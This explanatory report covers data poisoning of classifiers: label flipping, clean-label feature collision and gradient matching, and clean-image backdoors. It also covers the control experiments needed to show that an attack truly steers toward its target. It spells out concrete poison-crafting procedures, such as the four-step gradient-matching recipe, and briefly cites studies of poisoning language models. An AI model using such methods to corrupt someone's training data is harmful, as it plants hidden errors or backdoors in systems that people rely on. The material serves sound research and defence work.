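# Clean-label and label-flipping data poisoning, and the control experiments that test whether an attack really steers toward its target

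## What a poisoning experiment changes and what it counts as success

In data poisoning, an attacker plants a small number of altered examples in a machine-learning model's training data, and someone else unknowingly trains the model on them. Label flipping gives some examples wrong labels but leaves their inputs unchanged, while clean-label poisoning changes the inputs and keeps every label correct. Researchers usually summarize either kind of attack by its attack success rate. This rate can be high for reasons that have little to do with the attacker's aim, so researchers need to run control experiments alongside the attack to check.

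Much training data comes from the open web, where outsiders can add or change content. *SAGE* (Han, Atefi and colleagues, 2026), a paper on filtering poison out of training sets, cites a finding by Carlini and colleagues that an attacker could have controlled 0.01% of LAION-400M, a web-scale image collection, by buying expired domains that the collection still links to. That is about 40,000 of its 400 million examples.

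### Training, labels and one dog

A classifier is a program that takes an input, say a photograph, and outputs one class from a fixed list. In supervised training, its builder supplies a large set of inputs, each with a label that names its class. A training algorithm then adjusts the model's internal numbers, its parameters, until the outputs match the labels as closely as possible. For $N$ examples $(x_i, y_i)$, training looks for the parameters

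$$\theta(D) = \arg\min_{\theta} \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathcal{L}\big(F(x_i,\theta),\, y_i\big),$$

where $F(x,\theta)$ is the model's output for input $x$, and the loss $\mathcal{L}$ grows as that output departs from the label. No term here depends on whether a label is true. If a photograph of a dog carries the label "cat", training pushes the model towards "cat" on that photograph just as it would for a real cat. Label flipping needs nothing more than that. Clean-label poisoning works through the other half of the pair, $x_i$.

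In the running example, a victim trains an image classifier on CIFAR-10, a standard research dataset with ten classes, 50,000 training images and 10,000 test images that are not used in training. The attacker wants the model to label one test photograph of a dog, the target input, as "cat", the attacker's class. The poison budget is 1% of the training set, or 500 images. *Just How Toxic is Data Poisoning?* (Schwarzschild, Goldblum and colleagues, 2020), a benchmark that put rival attacks through the same tests, used the same budget for models trained from scratch. When the benchmark held the budget at 1% and varied the size of the training set, attack success changed with no consistent trend. A budget should therefore be given as both a percentage and a number of images.

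Once the attacker has turned the training set $D$ into a poisoned version $D'$, the attack on the dog $x^t$ works if $F(x^t, \theta(D')) = y^{\text{adv}}$, where $y^{\text{adv}}$ is "cat". The attacker picks $D'$ before the victim trains, and so has to solve one optimisation problem with another nested inside it. *Witches' Brew* (Geiping, Fowl and colleagues, 2020) points out that an attacker with no constraints could avoid this problem by inserting the target photograph itself with the label "cat". A network large enough to fit its training data would fit that example too. Most research concerns attackers who cannot insert the target, or who expect somebody to look at the data.

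### Two axes, and the trigger that cuts across them

Attacks differ first in the attacker's goal. A targeted attack changes the model's output for particular inputs and leaves its other behaviour unchanged. An indiscriminate attack, which many papers call untargeted, lowers accuracy in general. Security researchers classify targeted attacks as integrity attacks and indiscriminate ones as availability attacks. The attack on the dog is targeted. An indiscriminate attacker with the same 500 images would try to cause more mistakes anywhere among the 10,000 test images.

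Poisoning attacks also differ in what the attacker changes. A label flipper might take 500 training photographs of dogs that resemble the target and relabel them as cats, which moves the model's boundary between the two classes so that the target falls on the cat side. A clean-label attacker would take 500 photographs of cats, keep the label "cat", and change the pixels slightly, in ways chosen so that training on these photographs also moves the target towards "cat".

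Fendley, Staley and colleagues (2025), in *A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models*, define a clean-label attack as one in which a human labeller would give every altered example the label it carries. They add that researchers rarely check this with human labellers and instead assume that a small change keeps the label correct. That assumption can fail, as Schwarzschild and colleagues show with an attack presented as clean-label that turns a photograph of a cat into something unrecognisable.

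Backdoor attacks add a trigger, a pattern such as a small patch in the corner of an image. The victim's model learns to output the attacker's class whenever the trigger is present, so the attacker need not choose a target input in advance but does have to add the trigger at test time. *Dataset Security for Machine Learning* (Goldblum, Tsipras and colleagues, 2020) mainly divides attacks by whether they tamper with training alone or with both training and testing. *Data Poisoning in Deep Learning* (Zhao, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) places most backdoors in a third group that changes both inputs and labels. The classic backdoor does change both, but a trigger can also work with changes to only one of them. Han and colleagues test four backdoors that put the trigger only on images already in the attacker's class. *Label Poisoning is All You Need* (Jha, Hayase and Oh, 2023) introduced FLIP, which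 changed 2% of the CIFAR-10 labels and no training images, and produced a backdoor that worked 99.4% of the time.

| Attack | Training labels | Training inputs | Test input |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label flipping | some wrong | unchanged | unchanged |
| Clean-label poisoning | all correct | some altered | unchanged |
| Classic backdoor | wrong on the altered examples | trigger added | trigger added |
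| Clean-label backdoor | all correct | trigger added within the attacker's class | trigger added |
| Label-flipping backdoor (FLIP) | some wrong | unchanged | trigger added |

### Two numbers

With a single target, one training run gives a single yes or no. To get a rate, researchers repeat the whole procedure $n$ times, each time with a new target $x_j$ and new poison, and count:

$$\text{ASR} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}\big[F(x_j,\theta_j) = y_j^{\text{adv}}\big], \qquad \text{clean accuracy} = \frac{1}{|D_{\text{test}}|}\sum_{(x,y)\in D_{\text{test}}} \mathbf{1}\big[F(x,\theta)=y\big].$$

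The symbol $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ equals 1 when the statement in the brackets is true and 0 otherwise.

Suppose the attacker tries 20 different dogs, each with its own 500 poisons, and the poisoned models classify 15 of the dogs as "cat". The ASR is 15/20, or 75%. If the models also classify 9,487 of the 10,000 test images correctly on average, the clean accuracy is 94.87%. Han and colleagues measured both percentages, though not for dogs in particular, in 20 trials of the gradient-matching attack from *Witches' Brew*, using the smallest pixel change they tested and no defence.

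Clean accuracy shows whether the model still works, but almost nothing else about a targeted attack. Misreading one dog as a cat lowers accuracy by 1/10,000, or 0.01 percentage points, while the accuracy of the poisoned models varied across the 20 trials with a standard deviation of 0.06 points. Accuracy can barely change even when the model misclassifies a whole class, if that class is rare. In *Poisoned Acoustics* (2026), relabelling 96 trucks as cars, 1% of the training set, made the model classify 94.9% of test trucks as cars, while overall accuracy fell from 87.6% to 87.4%. Trucks made up about 3% of the data, so misclassifying all of them could lower accuracy by about 3 points at most. A fall of only 0.2 points is still odd if the clean model classified nearly every truck correctly. Perhaps it already misread many of them as something other than cars, or chance variation between runs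 offset the loss.

One training run is enough to measure a backdoor's success rate, because the experimenter can add the trigger to many test images and count how many the model puts in the attacker's class. Studies differ in which inputs they count. Han and colleagues use all 9,000 test images outside the attacker's class. Dey and Islam (2026), in *Space Over Statistic, Retraining Over Ranking*, a study of defences against FLIP, use the 1,000 test images of one source class. *Does Reasoning Mitigate Backdoor Attacks?* (2026) counts only inputs that the backdoored model gets right without the trigger, which excludes ordinary mistakes. Alparslan (2026), in *Targeted In-Context Poisoning of Tabular Foundation Models*, applies a similar filter to an attack without a trigger, keeping only the targets that the model classifies correctly when there is no attack (1,307 of 1,480 for one model).

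These choices change the measured success rate. If the clean model already classified two of the 20 dogs as cats, and both are among the 15 successes, Alparslan's rule gives 13 out of 18, or 72%. If the poisoned model classified three of the five failures as horses, an indiscriminate attacker, who counts any wrong class as a success, would report 18 out of 20, or 90%.

### Target alignment

An ASR of 75% means that 15 of 20 dogs were classified as cats. The attacker makes the stronger claim that poison built for those dogs and that class caused the errors. Target alignment is the degree to which this claim holds, which depends on what would have happened otherwise. If the attacker had built the poison for a different photograph, this dog should still have been classified as a dog. If the attacker's class had been "truck", the dog should not have been classified as a cat. And if the wrong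 labels had been assigned to training images at random, breaking the link between input and label, the effect should have disappeared. If the effect survives this randomization, something other than the attacker's aim is producing it.

The same model can't be trained on two datasets at once for comparison, so an experimenter trains a second model with one thing scrambled and subtracts its attack success rate (ASR) from the first model's. The evidence for alignment is this difference, $\text{ASR}_{\text{attack}} - \text{ASR}_{\text{control}}$, never a single rate.

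Alparslan's experiment is perhaps the simplest published example. His models predict the label of a table row from labelled rows supplied at prediction time. In one arm, he replaced a few of those rows with exact copies of the row being predicted, but with the wrong label. In the other, he replaced the same rows with the same copies, but with the true label. One wrong-label copy flipped 53% of previously correct predictions in one model and 65% in another, while true-label copies flipped almost none. The arms differ only in the copies' label, so the label caused the difference.

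Without a second arm, an experiment cannot rule out at least three other explanations for a high ASR. One is that the two classes are easy to confuse. Dey and Islam trained on entirely correct labels and still found that 6.1% of dog images with the trigger were classified as "cat", compared with 0.1% of truck images classified as "deer". An ASR of 6% would therefore be no evidence of steering from dog to cat, but it would be about sixty times the ordinary error from truck to deer.

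General damage to the model can also produce a success. A model that outputs "cat" for everything scores an ASR of 100% on the dogs, but its clean accuracy of 10% reveals the damage. Milder damage would be easy to miss. If 500 wrong labels make the model slightly too likely to output "cat", so that it misclassifies 50 more of the 1,000 test dogs, clean accuracy drops by only half a point. Any target near the boundary is misclassified too, and the attacker counts a success that many other poisons would also have produced.

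The remaining possible explanation is that the inserted images themselves, whether extra copies of a photograph or 500 images with strange pixels, disturb the prediction regardless of their labels.

Comparing poisoned runs with clean ones can rule out coincidence, but it can't show by itself whether the poison steers the model toward its target or has a less specific effect. In *Phantom Transfer* (2026), a study of poisoned training data for language models, the mean attack success rate was 0.51 over 32 poisoned runs and 0.0025 over 32 matched runs on clean data, a difference too large to be coincidence.

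Changing the target image after the poison is built helps show whether an attack steers toward that particular target. When Schwarzschild and colleagues mirrored the target image, the success of one clean-label attack, feature collision, fell from 92% to 7%, so the poison was not pushing everything that looked like the target into the attacker's class. *Does Target Alignment Mean Target Recovery?* (2026) makes a similar comparison for images altered at test time, not for poisoned training sets. It defines the target-specific effect as the rise in a classifier's score for the intended class minus the average rise for 16 randomly drawn classes, all measured on the same altered image.

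### The arms and their names

Each condition of an experiment is an arm. Besides the full attack, five matter here.

- Unpoisoned baseline: train with no poison and score the same test inputs.
- True-label control: insert the same inputs as the attack, each with its correct label.
- Label-only control: put the attack's labels on unaltered inputs.
- Shuffled-label control: keep the number of labels of each class and reassign them at random.
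- Mismatched-target control: train on poison built for one target and score it on another.

Some control arms don't suit certain attacks because they would repeat them. Clean-label poisons already have correct labels, so a true-label control would be the same as the attack. A label-only control would be the same as a label-flipping attack, which doesn't alter the inputs.

"Clean-label" and "label-only" can each refer to either an attack or a control. "Clean-label" normally describes an attack, where the training set contains poison, but Dey and Islam use "clean-label control" and "clean-label floor" for models they trained on correct labels with no attack. Jha and colleagues call their attack "label-only", but the term also describes an experimental arm that isolates the effect of the labels. In *Delta-Influence* (2024), a method for tracing poisoned training examples, "label-only" refers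 to a variant of the tracing procedure that changes a test input's label but not its image.

From here on, "clean-label" refers only to attacks, and a model trained without poison is called the unpoisoned baseline, even if the original paper uses another name. "Label-only" refers only to the control. Attacks that work through labels alone, including FLIP, are called label flipping. This report also stops using "target class", because backdoor papers use it for the class the attacker wants, while papers on single-image attacks call that class the base class and use "target" for the image under attack.

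## Label flipping: how wrong labels move a prediction

The simplest poison for the running example is the dog photograph itself, labeled "cat". Although most research rules it out, it is the best place to start because it pushes the model in exactly the direction the attacker wants, and other label flips only approximate that push.

### A copy of the target with the wrong label

Training changes a model's parameters in small steps. At each step the algorithm computes the gradient of the loss, a vector that points in the direction in which the loss rises fastest, and moves the parameters the opposite way. The attacker wants steps that lower the loss on the target under the label "cat", so the gradient they want is

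$$g_{\text{adv}}(\theta) = \nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}\big(F(x^t,\theta),\, y^{\text{adv}}\big).$$

A poisoned example $(x_p, y_p)$ contributes the gradient $\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}(F(x_p,\theta), y_p)$. Cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between two vectors, measures how well the two gradients agree, from −1 (opposite) to 1 (same direction). If the poison is the target with the attacker's label, then $x_p = x^t$ and $y_p = y^{\text{adv}}$, and

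$$\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}\big(F(x_p,\theta), y_p\big) = g_{\text{adv}}(\theta), \qquad \cos = \frac{g_{\text{adv}} \cdot g_{\text{adv}}}{\|g_{\text{adv}}\|\,\|g_{\text{adv}}\|} = 1.$$

This holds for any parameters at which the gradient isn't zero, so the attacker doesn't need to know anything about the victim's network. If the victim randomly crops or mirrors images during training, the copy used in a given step differs slightly from the target, and the similarity drops below 1.

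The right direction doesn't guarantee success, because the victim averages gradients over the whole training set and one copy among 50,000 has a weight of 1/50,000. One copy can still be enough in a large network, because the gradients of the other examples shrink as the network fits them, while the copy's gradient stays large until the network fits the copy too. A linear classifier, which separates classes with a flat boundary, may never fit it. (Alparslan's wrong-label copies needed no gradient at all, since his models read the labelled rows at prediction time.)

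Other examples can do the same work. Koh, Steinhardt and Liang (2018), in *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses*, start from the condition that the victim's parameters $\hat\theta$ satisfy when training has finished:

$$\sum_{\text{clean}} \nabla_\theta \ell(\hat\theta; x, y) + \sum_{\text{poison}} \nabla_\theta \ell(\hat\theta; \tilde x, \tilde y) = 0.$$

The poison enters only through the sum of its gradients. If the loss is strictly convex, and so has a single minimum, any other poison whose gradients have the same sum at $\hat\theta$ produces the same model. Deep networks don't have convex losses, but the idea still serves as a guide. An attacker who can't insert the mislabelled dog can look for examples whose gradients add up to nearly the same vector.

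In logistic regression, a common linear classifier, the gradient of an example with input $x$ and label $y$ (+1 or −1) is a positive number times $-yx$. Two examples with the same label therefore have gradients exactly as similar in direction as their inputs. A training photograph of a dog, relabelled "cat", moves the target's prediction towards "cat" to the extent that it resembles the target.

### Flips from one class to another, and random flips

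Most attackers who flip labels can't count on having a near-copy of the target in the training set. A linear model trained by least squares shows what they can achieve with other images. It gives the target a score for each class and outputs the class with the highest one. Each score is a sum over the training examples that carry that label:

$$s_c(x^t) = \sum_{i:\, y_i = c} \alpha_i.$$

The weight $\alpha_i$ depends on the inputs but not on the labels, and it tends to be large for training images that resemble the target. Relabelling a dog image as a cat moves its weight from the dog score to the cat score.

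Suppose the attacker relabels a randomly chosen share $q$ of the dogs as cats. On average the dog score falls to $(1-q)\,s_{\text{dog}}$ and the cat score rises to $s_{\text{cat}} + q\,s_{\text{dog}}$, so "cat" overtakes "dog" when

$$q > \frac{s_{\text{dog}} - s_{\text{cat}}}{2\, s_{\text{dog}}}.$$

A budget of 500 labels covers a tenth of CIFAR-10's 5,000 training dogs. At $q = 0.1$, the flips change the prediction only for targets whose cat score was already above 80% of their dog score. Changing the prediction for a typical dog, whose cat score is near zero, would require flipping about half of the dog labels. The attacker does much better by choosing the 500 dogs with the largest weights for the target. If those 500 contribute more than half of the dog score, relabelling them as cats is enough even when the cat score starts at zero.

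The share of the class that is relabelled therefore matters more than the share of the training set. The 96 relabelled trucks in *Poisoned Acoustics* were 1% of the training set but roughly a third of the trucks. By the rule above, flipping a third of a class moves the prediction to the attacker's class for every target whose score for that class was at least a third of its score for the true class. That study did not use a least-squares model, so the rule is only a rough guide to why so few labels had such a large effect.

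Random flips behave differently. If a share $p$ of all labels in a ten-class problem changes to a randomly chosen wrong class, the average score of every class becomes

$$\Big(1 - \tfrac{10}{9}p\Big)\, s_c + \tfrac{p}{9}\, S,$$

where $S$ is the sum of all ten scores. The second term is the same for every class, so it can't favour any of them. The first shrinks the gaps between classes without changing their order. With 20% of labels flipped, each gap is 22% smaller on average. Some predictions still change, because chance decides which labels flip and a small gap is easy to overturn, but the errors lean towards no particular class.

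Limited measurements are consistent with this. In *Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning*, Khan and Abusaqer (2026) compared random flips with a classic backdoor on MNIST (handwritten digits) and Fashion-MNIST (items of clothing), using 8,000 training and 2,000 test images from each. They trained logistic regression, a linear support vector machine (SVM), which also has a flat boundary, and a random forest, which combines the votes of 100 decision trees. For the flips, they gave a random wrong label to 5%, 10% or 20% of the training images, chosen at random. For the backdoor, they stamped a white 3 × 3 square on the same shares of images and relabelled them all as class 0. The table gives their results at 20%. Drops in clean accuracy are in percentage points.

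| Data and model | Accuracy without poison | Fall, random flips | Fall, backdoor | Backdoor ASR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, logistic regression | 90.05% | 7.05 | 0.25 | 98.84% |
| MNIST, linear SVM | 84.00% | 4.95 | 1.15 | 99.56% |
| MNIST, random forest | 94.75% | 0.75 | 0.50 | 100% |
| Fashion-MNIST, logistic regression | 82.95% | 5.00 | 0.95 | 98.67% |
| Fashion-MNIST, linear SVM | 76.65% | 6.00 | 3.30 | 99.39% |
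| Fashion-MNIST, random forest | 84.55% | 0.20 | 0.10 | 100% |

The random flips lowered the linear models' accuracy by 5 to 7 percentage points. The forest's accuracy barely changed, and its largest drop in the table was 0.75 points, or 15 test images. The backdoor reduced accuracy less than the random flips did in every row, but the models still classified nearly every stamped image as class 0.

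Label counts explain much of the contrast. This MNIST subset has about 800 training images per digit, and a 20% random flip mislabels about 160 of them, spread over nine wrong classes. Each digit keeps about 640 correct labels, against about 18 for any single wrong class. In the backdoor arm, almost every image with the white square carries the same wrong label.

The experiment is weaker as evidence that random flips do not steer predictions toward a particular class. Khan and Abusaqer did not measure ASR for the flips, because random flips have no target class. They infer general damage from the macro-F1 score, which weights every class equally and fell about as far as accuracy did. They also used a single random seed, and the results are noisy. On Fashion-MNIST, the SVM lost 6.6 points with 10% of labels flipped but only 6.0 with 20%. They did not test flips from one chosen class to another.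 At their lowest rate, 5%, an attacker making such flips could have changed 400 labels, enough to relabel half of one class.

### Flips chosen by an optimiser

An attacker with access to the training data can use optimisation to choose which labels to flip. One early method, alfa (2012), looks for wrongly labelled points that a clean model fits badly and the poisoned model fits well, because fitting such points should require a large change to the model.

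Koh and colleagues tested a variant on the Enron spam dataset with a linear SVM. Their attacker could take any of the 1,035 test emails, reverse its label and add it to the 4,137 training emails, up to a poison budget of 3%, or about 124 emails. This favoured the attacker, since each added email was a mislabelled copy of a test email. Even so, the test error rose by only about 2%, from a base of 3%. Attacks that also chose the inputs raised it by 15 to 20%, even though they had to get past several filters for suspicious data, while alfa had to get past only one.

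Copies with a perfect gradient had so little effect because the identity applies to one test input at a time, and the attacker in this experiment wanted errors across the whole test set. A copy that strongly shifts the prediction for its own email may not shift the prediction for the next one. A linear model also can't bend its boundary around each copied email. Two percent of the test set is about 21 emails, far fewer than the attacker was allowed to add.

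The copies were more useful for guiding another of their attacks. The attacker first trains a private model on the clean data plus up to 33 copies each of many mislabelled test emails, far more than the budget allows. The attacker then searches for a small set of poisoned points whose gradients cancel those of the clean data at that model's parameters, as in the condition above. This attack raised the error to 22.5% with 3% poison.

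Koh and colleagues concluded that changing labels alone gives an attacker little power compared with changing inputs as well. They tested a linear model on one dataset in 2018, and the attack aimed to raise general error, so the result provides little evidence about targeted flips or neural networks. FLIP has since produced a reliable backdoor in neural networks by changing only labels.

### Relabelling images that share a feature

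A backdoor usually needs a trigger in the training images, which an attacker who can only change labels can't add. Clean-image backdoors instead use a feature that some of the images already have as the trigger. *Clean-image* means that the attacker changes only labels, so it is nearly the opposite of "clean-label".

*Clean-image Backdoor Attacks* (2024) gives an example in which the attacker relabels every photograph taken on a cloudy day as a chosen class, and the model can learn to associate clouds with that class. To get that prediction later, the attacker submits a photograph that happens to be cloudy or edits one to look cloudy.

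The method in the paper uses a feature that people would not notice. It multiplies the pixels in the bottom-right 3 × 3 corner of each image by fixed random weights and adds up the results. Images with totals in the top 5% have the feature. The cut-off matches the poison budget so that the attacker can relabel every image with the feature, since any that kept their true labels would weaken the rule. At test time, a small change to the corner pixels gives any image the feature.

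When the attacker could flip 5% of CIFAR-10 labels, ResNet20, a standard convolutional network, put 89.9% of test images that naturally had the feature into the attacker's class, compared with 48.2% of images the attacker had edited. For a small transformer, the rates were 62.7% and 39.1%. With a 2% budget, the attack failed on most edited images but still succeeded with high probability on natural ones.

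When the attack makes the model assign a natural image from another class to the attacker's class, that also counts as an error on the clean test set, because the natural images are part of that set. If 5% of the 10,000 test images have the feature, that is 500 images, of which about 450 belong to classes other than the attacker's. The model assigns 89.9% of those to the attacker's class, so it classifies at most about 45 correctly. A clean model that was right on 90% of them would classify 405 correctly. The difference of 360 images would lower clean accuracy by about 3.6 points. The paper calls its accuracy loss "quite slight", which is hard to reconcile with this estimate unless the clean model was already poor on those images.

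In *Breaking the Stealth-Potency Trade-off in Clean-Image Backdoors with Generative Trigger Optimization*, Xu, Yang and colleagues also argue, in general terms, that accuracy falls in proportion to the poison rate because test images share the feature about as often as training images do. In their comparison of methods across six image datasets, a baseline with 10% of labels changed reached an attack success rate of 50.9% and lost 8.6 points of accuracy. That is close to the 9 points expected in a ten-class problem if the model misclassified nearly every image with the feature.

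The paper's own attack, GCB, looks for a better feature. One network learns to generate realistic images with a switch that is either on or off, and a second network learns to tell which setting produced an image. Both networks also receive the true class, so that the switch controls something unrelated to the class, such as the background colour. The attacker relabels the training images that look most like the "on" setting, and at test time uses the generator to redraw an image with the switch on. Because the feature is easy to detect, a few relabelled examples are enough. On average, GCB reached an ASR of 92.1% with 0.5% of labels changed and lost 0.6 points of accuracy. The loss is still about as large as the poison rate, and GCB reduces it by needing fewer changed labels.

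The loss can also fall mainly on one class. Xu and colleagues tested an earlier clean-image attack that relabels images from one source class. They used VOC 2007, a dataset of photographs that each contain several kinds of object. The model's mean average precision, a standard score for labeling such photographs, was 91.8 over all classes but 74.8 on the source class. With GCB, the scores were 93.9 and 93.5, but its ASR was 67.5%, compared with 87.5% for the earlier attack.

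### How many labels have to change

For some models, we can calculate exactly how many label flips it takes to change one prediction. In the least-squares model with two classes, labelled +1 and −1, the target's score is $\sum_i \alpha_i y_i$, where $\alpha_i$ is the weight on training label $y_i$, and the sign of the score decides the class. If the score is positive, flipping label $i$ lowers it by $2\alpha_i y_i$, so the attacker needs the fewest flips by starting with the largest $\alpha_i y_i$ and working down until the sign changes. For example, if the score is 0.6 and the four largest terms are 0.10, 0.08, 0.07 and 0.06, flipping the first three labels lowers the score by 0.50 and flipping all four lowers it by 0.62, so the attacker needs at least four flips.

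Mohgaonkar, Gosch and colleagues (2026), in *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning*, extend exact certification to infinitely wide neural networks. They define the certified radius of a test input as the largest number of label flips that cannot change its prediction, whichever labels the attacker picks. Their method uses a known equivalence between these networks and kernel methods. In one version of this equivalence, the prediction is again a weighted sum of labels. An earlier exact method handled only a few hundred training points, whereas theirs scales to datasets like CIFAR-10. The guarantee covers the infinitely wide network, which a network of ordinary size only approximates.

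The calculation becomes much harder if the victim's training method is unknown. *On Robustness of Linear Classifiers to Targeted Data Poisoning* (Gupta, Prabhu and colleagues, 2025) studies the smallest number of label changes after which some linear classifier fits every training label and gives the target the attacker's class. The paper proves that deciding whether this number is below a given threshold is NP-complete, so no known method solves every case quickly as datasets grow. The proof converts a classic problem, finding the fewest points in a network that touch every link, into a question about which labels to flip.

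They therefore compute bounds. For the lower bound, they split the training data into small parts, solve each part exactly and add up the answers. A classifier that works for the whole dataset also works for each part, so the sum can't exceed the true number. For the upper bound, they add so many copies of the target with the attacker's label that the copies outnumber the real training set, train a linear classifier on the result, and count the original examples it gets wrong. Flipping those labels would make this classifier fit the dataset perfectly, so the true number can't be higher.

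For handwritten zeros and fours, the upper bound averaged about 11 labels out of 1,404, and in one case changing two labels was enough for a zero to be classified as a four. For pullovers and shirts from Fashion-MNIST, it averaged 1,390 out of 10,800. The lower bounds averaged only 0.03 and 0.01, so the true values could be anywhere in a wide range. The definition also inflates the count on data that no flat boundary separates. A linear model misclassifies some shirts as pullovers anyway, and the definition counts each of their labels as one that has to change, although an attacker would not need to change it.

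The bounds also describe what some classifier could do, and the victim's training may not produce that classifier. Gupta and colleagues flipped the labels they had identified and trained new models. These models gave the target the attacker's class 98% of the time on the pullovers and shirts, but only 17% of the time on the zeros and fours, which had seemed the easiest to attack.

They then flipped two and four times as many labels, choosing the additional ones at random. On a census dataset of about 80,000 people, the additional flips sharply reduced accuracy but did not make the targets any more likely to receive the attacker's class.

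## Clean-label poisoning: how correctly labelled examples move a prediction

A clean-label attacker can change the inputs but not the labels. A copy of the dog labelled "cat" would have exactly the gradient the attacker wants, but its label would be wrong. The attacker therefore looks for pixel changes that bring the gradients of correctly labelled cats close to that gradient. Feature collision (2018) does this only for the network's last layer, while gradient matching (2020) does it for all layers.

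### Feature collision

An image classifier works in layers. All the layers except the last turn the image into a list of numbers, its features, and the last layer is a linear classifier that picks a class from those features. Let $f(x)$ be the features of image $x$. Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Poison Frogs! Targeted Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks*, start from an ordinary image $b$ of the attacker's class, here a cat, and compute the poison

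$$x_p = \arg\min_x \; \|f(x) - f(x^t)\|_2^2 + \beta\,\|x - b\|_2^2.$$

The first term pulls the poison's features towards the dog's, the second keeps its pixels close to the cat photograph, and $\beta$ sets the balance between them. A human labeller sees a cat, while the network computes almost the same features as for the dog. The attacker finds $x_p$ by alternating two small steps. The first changes the pixels to bring the features closer to the dog's, and the second averages the result with the original cat photograph to pull the pixels back.

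The gradient of the last layer explains why this works. For an example with label $y$, the gradient of the usual classification loss with respect to the last layer's weights is

$$(\mathbf{p} - \mathbf{e}_y)\, f(x)^\top,$$

where $\mathbf{p}$ is the list of class probabilities that the model outputs and $\mathbf{e}_y$ has a 1 in the position of the label and zeros elsewhere. If the poison and the dog have the same features, the model gives them the same probabilities. The poison carries the label "cat", which is also the label the attacker wants for the dog, so the two gradients are identical. If the victim trains only the last layer, the features never change and the match holds at every step of training. The poison then acts as a mislabelled copy of the dog, although its label is correct.

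In transfer learning, many developers take a network that someone else has trained on a large dataset, freeze all but the last layer, and retrain that layer for their own task. Shafahi and colleagues retrained the last layer of InceptionV3, a network trained on the ImageNet photograph collection, on 900 images of dogs and 900 of fish. They then attacked each of 1,099 test images separately, using one poison image per attack. All 1,099 attacks succeeded, with a median confidence of 99.6% in the wrong class. Clean accuracy fell by an average of 0.2 points from 99.5%. The classifier's boundary rotated by an average of 23 degrees to put the poison on the side its label required, and this put the target on that side too.

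The set-up partly explains the perfect score. The last layer had 2,048 weights and was trained on only 1,801 images, so it could always fit every image, including the poison. Shafahi and colleagues warn that attacks on transfer learning won't generally reach 100%.

### When the whole network trains

The two gradients match in the last layer, but only while the features stay fixed. Shafahi and colleagues tested the attack without that condition on a small CIFAR-10 network that started from pretrained weights and then trained all its layers for ten more epochs (passes through the training data). An attack with a single poison failed. The boundary in the last layer hardly moved, and training instead changed the early layers until the poison's features were back among those of its own class, while the target's features stayed where they were. The collision had exploited flaws in the early layers,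 and training on the poison corrected them.

Two additions made the attack work again. The first is a watermark, a faint overlay of the target on each base image, $b \leftarrow \gamma x^t + (1-\gamma)b$, with $\gamma$ at 30%. The second is the use of 50 poisons made from 50 different base images. To keep the target away from all of them, the network would have to learn features that separate it from 50 dissimilar images, each containing a trace of it. The network in these experiments usually did not, and the target's features moved along with the poisons'. About 60% of these attacks made the network classify a bird as a dog. For airplanes classified as frogs, the success rate was 53% on random targets and 70% on the 50 airplanes that the clean network had classified correctly with the least confidence.

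A watermarked image that is 30% target and carries the attacker's label is already partway to a mislabelled copy of the target, so the watermark alone might change the prediction, without any feature collision. Shafahi and colleagues tested this with a leave-one-out ablation, which removes one component of a method at a time. They used 50 poison frogs and one airplane, which the clean network classified as an airplane with about 70% probability.

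| Version of the attack | Watermark | Base images | Feature optimisation | Attack succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full attack | yes | many | yes | yes |
| One base image | yes | one | yes | no |
| No optimisation | yes | many | no | no |
| No watermark | no | many | yes | no |

Adding a watermark was not enough to make the attack work on this airplane. The version with a single base image probably failed because training on many altered copies of one image makes a network resist that alteration, a known defence called adversarial training.

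The evidence is weak because the ablation covers one target and shows plots of features instead of success rates. The full attack fails on about 47% of random airplanes. If removing a component made no difference, and the runs were independent, all three reduced versions would fail about one time in ten ($0.47^3 \approx 0.10$). The ablation also can't show target alignment, because every version used poison made for the same airplane and was tested only on that airplane.

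### Gradient matching

Feature collision works poorly when the victim trains a network from random starting parameters. Geiping and colleagues tested several objectives with the same attack procedure, poisoning 1% of CIFAR-10 each time. On ResNet-18, an 18-layer network, feature collision succeeded 1.25% of the time, and their own objective, gradient matching, succeeded 90% of the time. On a six-layer network, with larger pixel changes, feature collision succeeded 52.5% of the time and gradient matching 86.25%.

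Gradient matching extends the match from the last layer to every parameter. Let $g_i(\theta) = \nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}(F(x_i+\Delta_i,\theta), y_i)$ be the gradient of poison $i$, a correctly labelled cat with pixel changes $\Delta_i$. Ideally, the average of these gradients over the $P$ poisons would equal $g_{\text{adv}}(\theta)$, the gradient that would misclassify the dog, at every $\theta$ that the victim's training passes through. That is out of reach, partly because the size of gradients varies enormously over training. Geiping and colleagues match the direction only, at one fixed $\theta$ taken from a clean model that the attacker has trained or downloaded. They minimise

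$$\mathcal{B}(\Delta,\theta) = 1 - \frac{\big\langle g_{\text{adv}}(\theta),\; \sum_{i=1}^{P} g_i(\theta)\big\rangle}{\|g_{\text{adv}}(\theta)\|\;\big\|\sum_{i=1}^{P} g_i(\theta)\big\|},$$

which is 1 minus the cosine similarity. A pixel's colour values run from 0 to 255, and the attacker may change each by at most a set amount, usually 8 or 16.

For the dog, the attack goes as follows.

1. Take a clean model and compute $g_{\text{adv}}$, the gradient for the dog with the label "cat".
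2. Pick 500 training photographs of cats and add small random changes to their pixels.
3. Adjust the pixels for 250 steps to lower $\mathcal{B}$, and after each step cut back any change that exceeds the limit. At each step, shift, crop and mirror the poisons at random, as the victim's training is likely to do.
4. Repeat from eight random starting points and keep the set of poisons with the lowest $\mathcal{B}$.

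The attacker doesn't have to simulate the victim's training, so the attack needs little computation. Geiping and colleagues estimated that an earlier method, MetaPoison, would need over 500 days on one graphics processor to poison ImageNet, while theirs took less than four hours. With 0.05% of ImageNet altered by at most 8 colour levels, their attack succeeded against 80% of the ResNet-18 models they trained from scratch.

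### An example with two parameters

Suppose the network had just two parameters and the gradient that would misclassify the dog were $g_{\text{adv}} = (3, 4)$, which has length 5. The attacker has two cat photographs. Before any change, their gradients are $(0.4, -0.2)$ and $(0.1, -0.1)$, which add up to $(0.5, -0.3)$. The cosine is

$$\frac{3(0.5) + 4(-0.3)}{5 \times 0.583} \approx 0.10,$$

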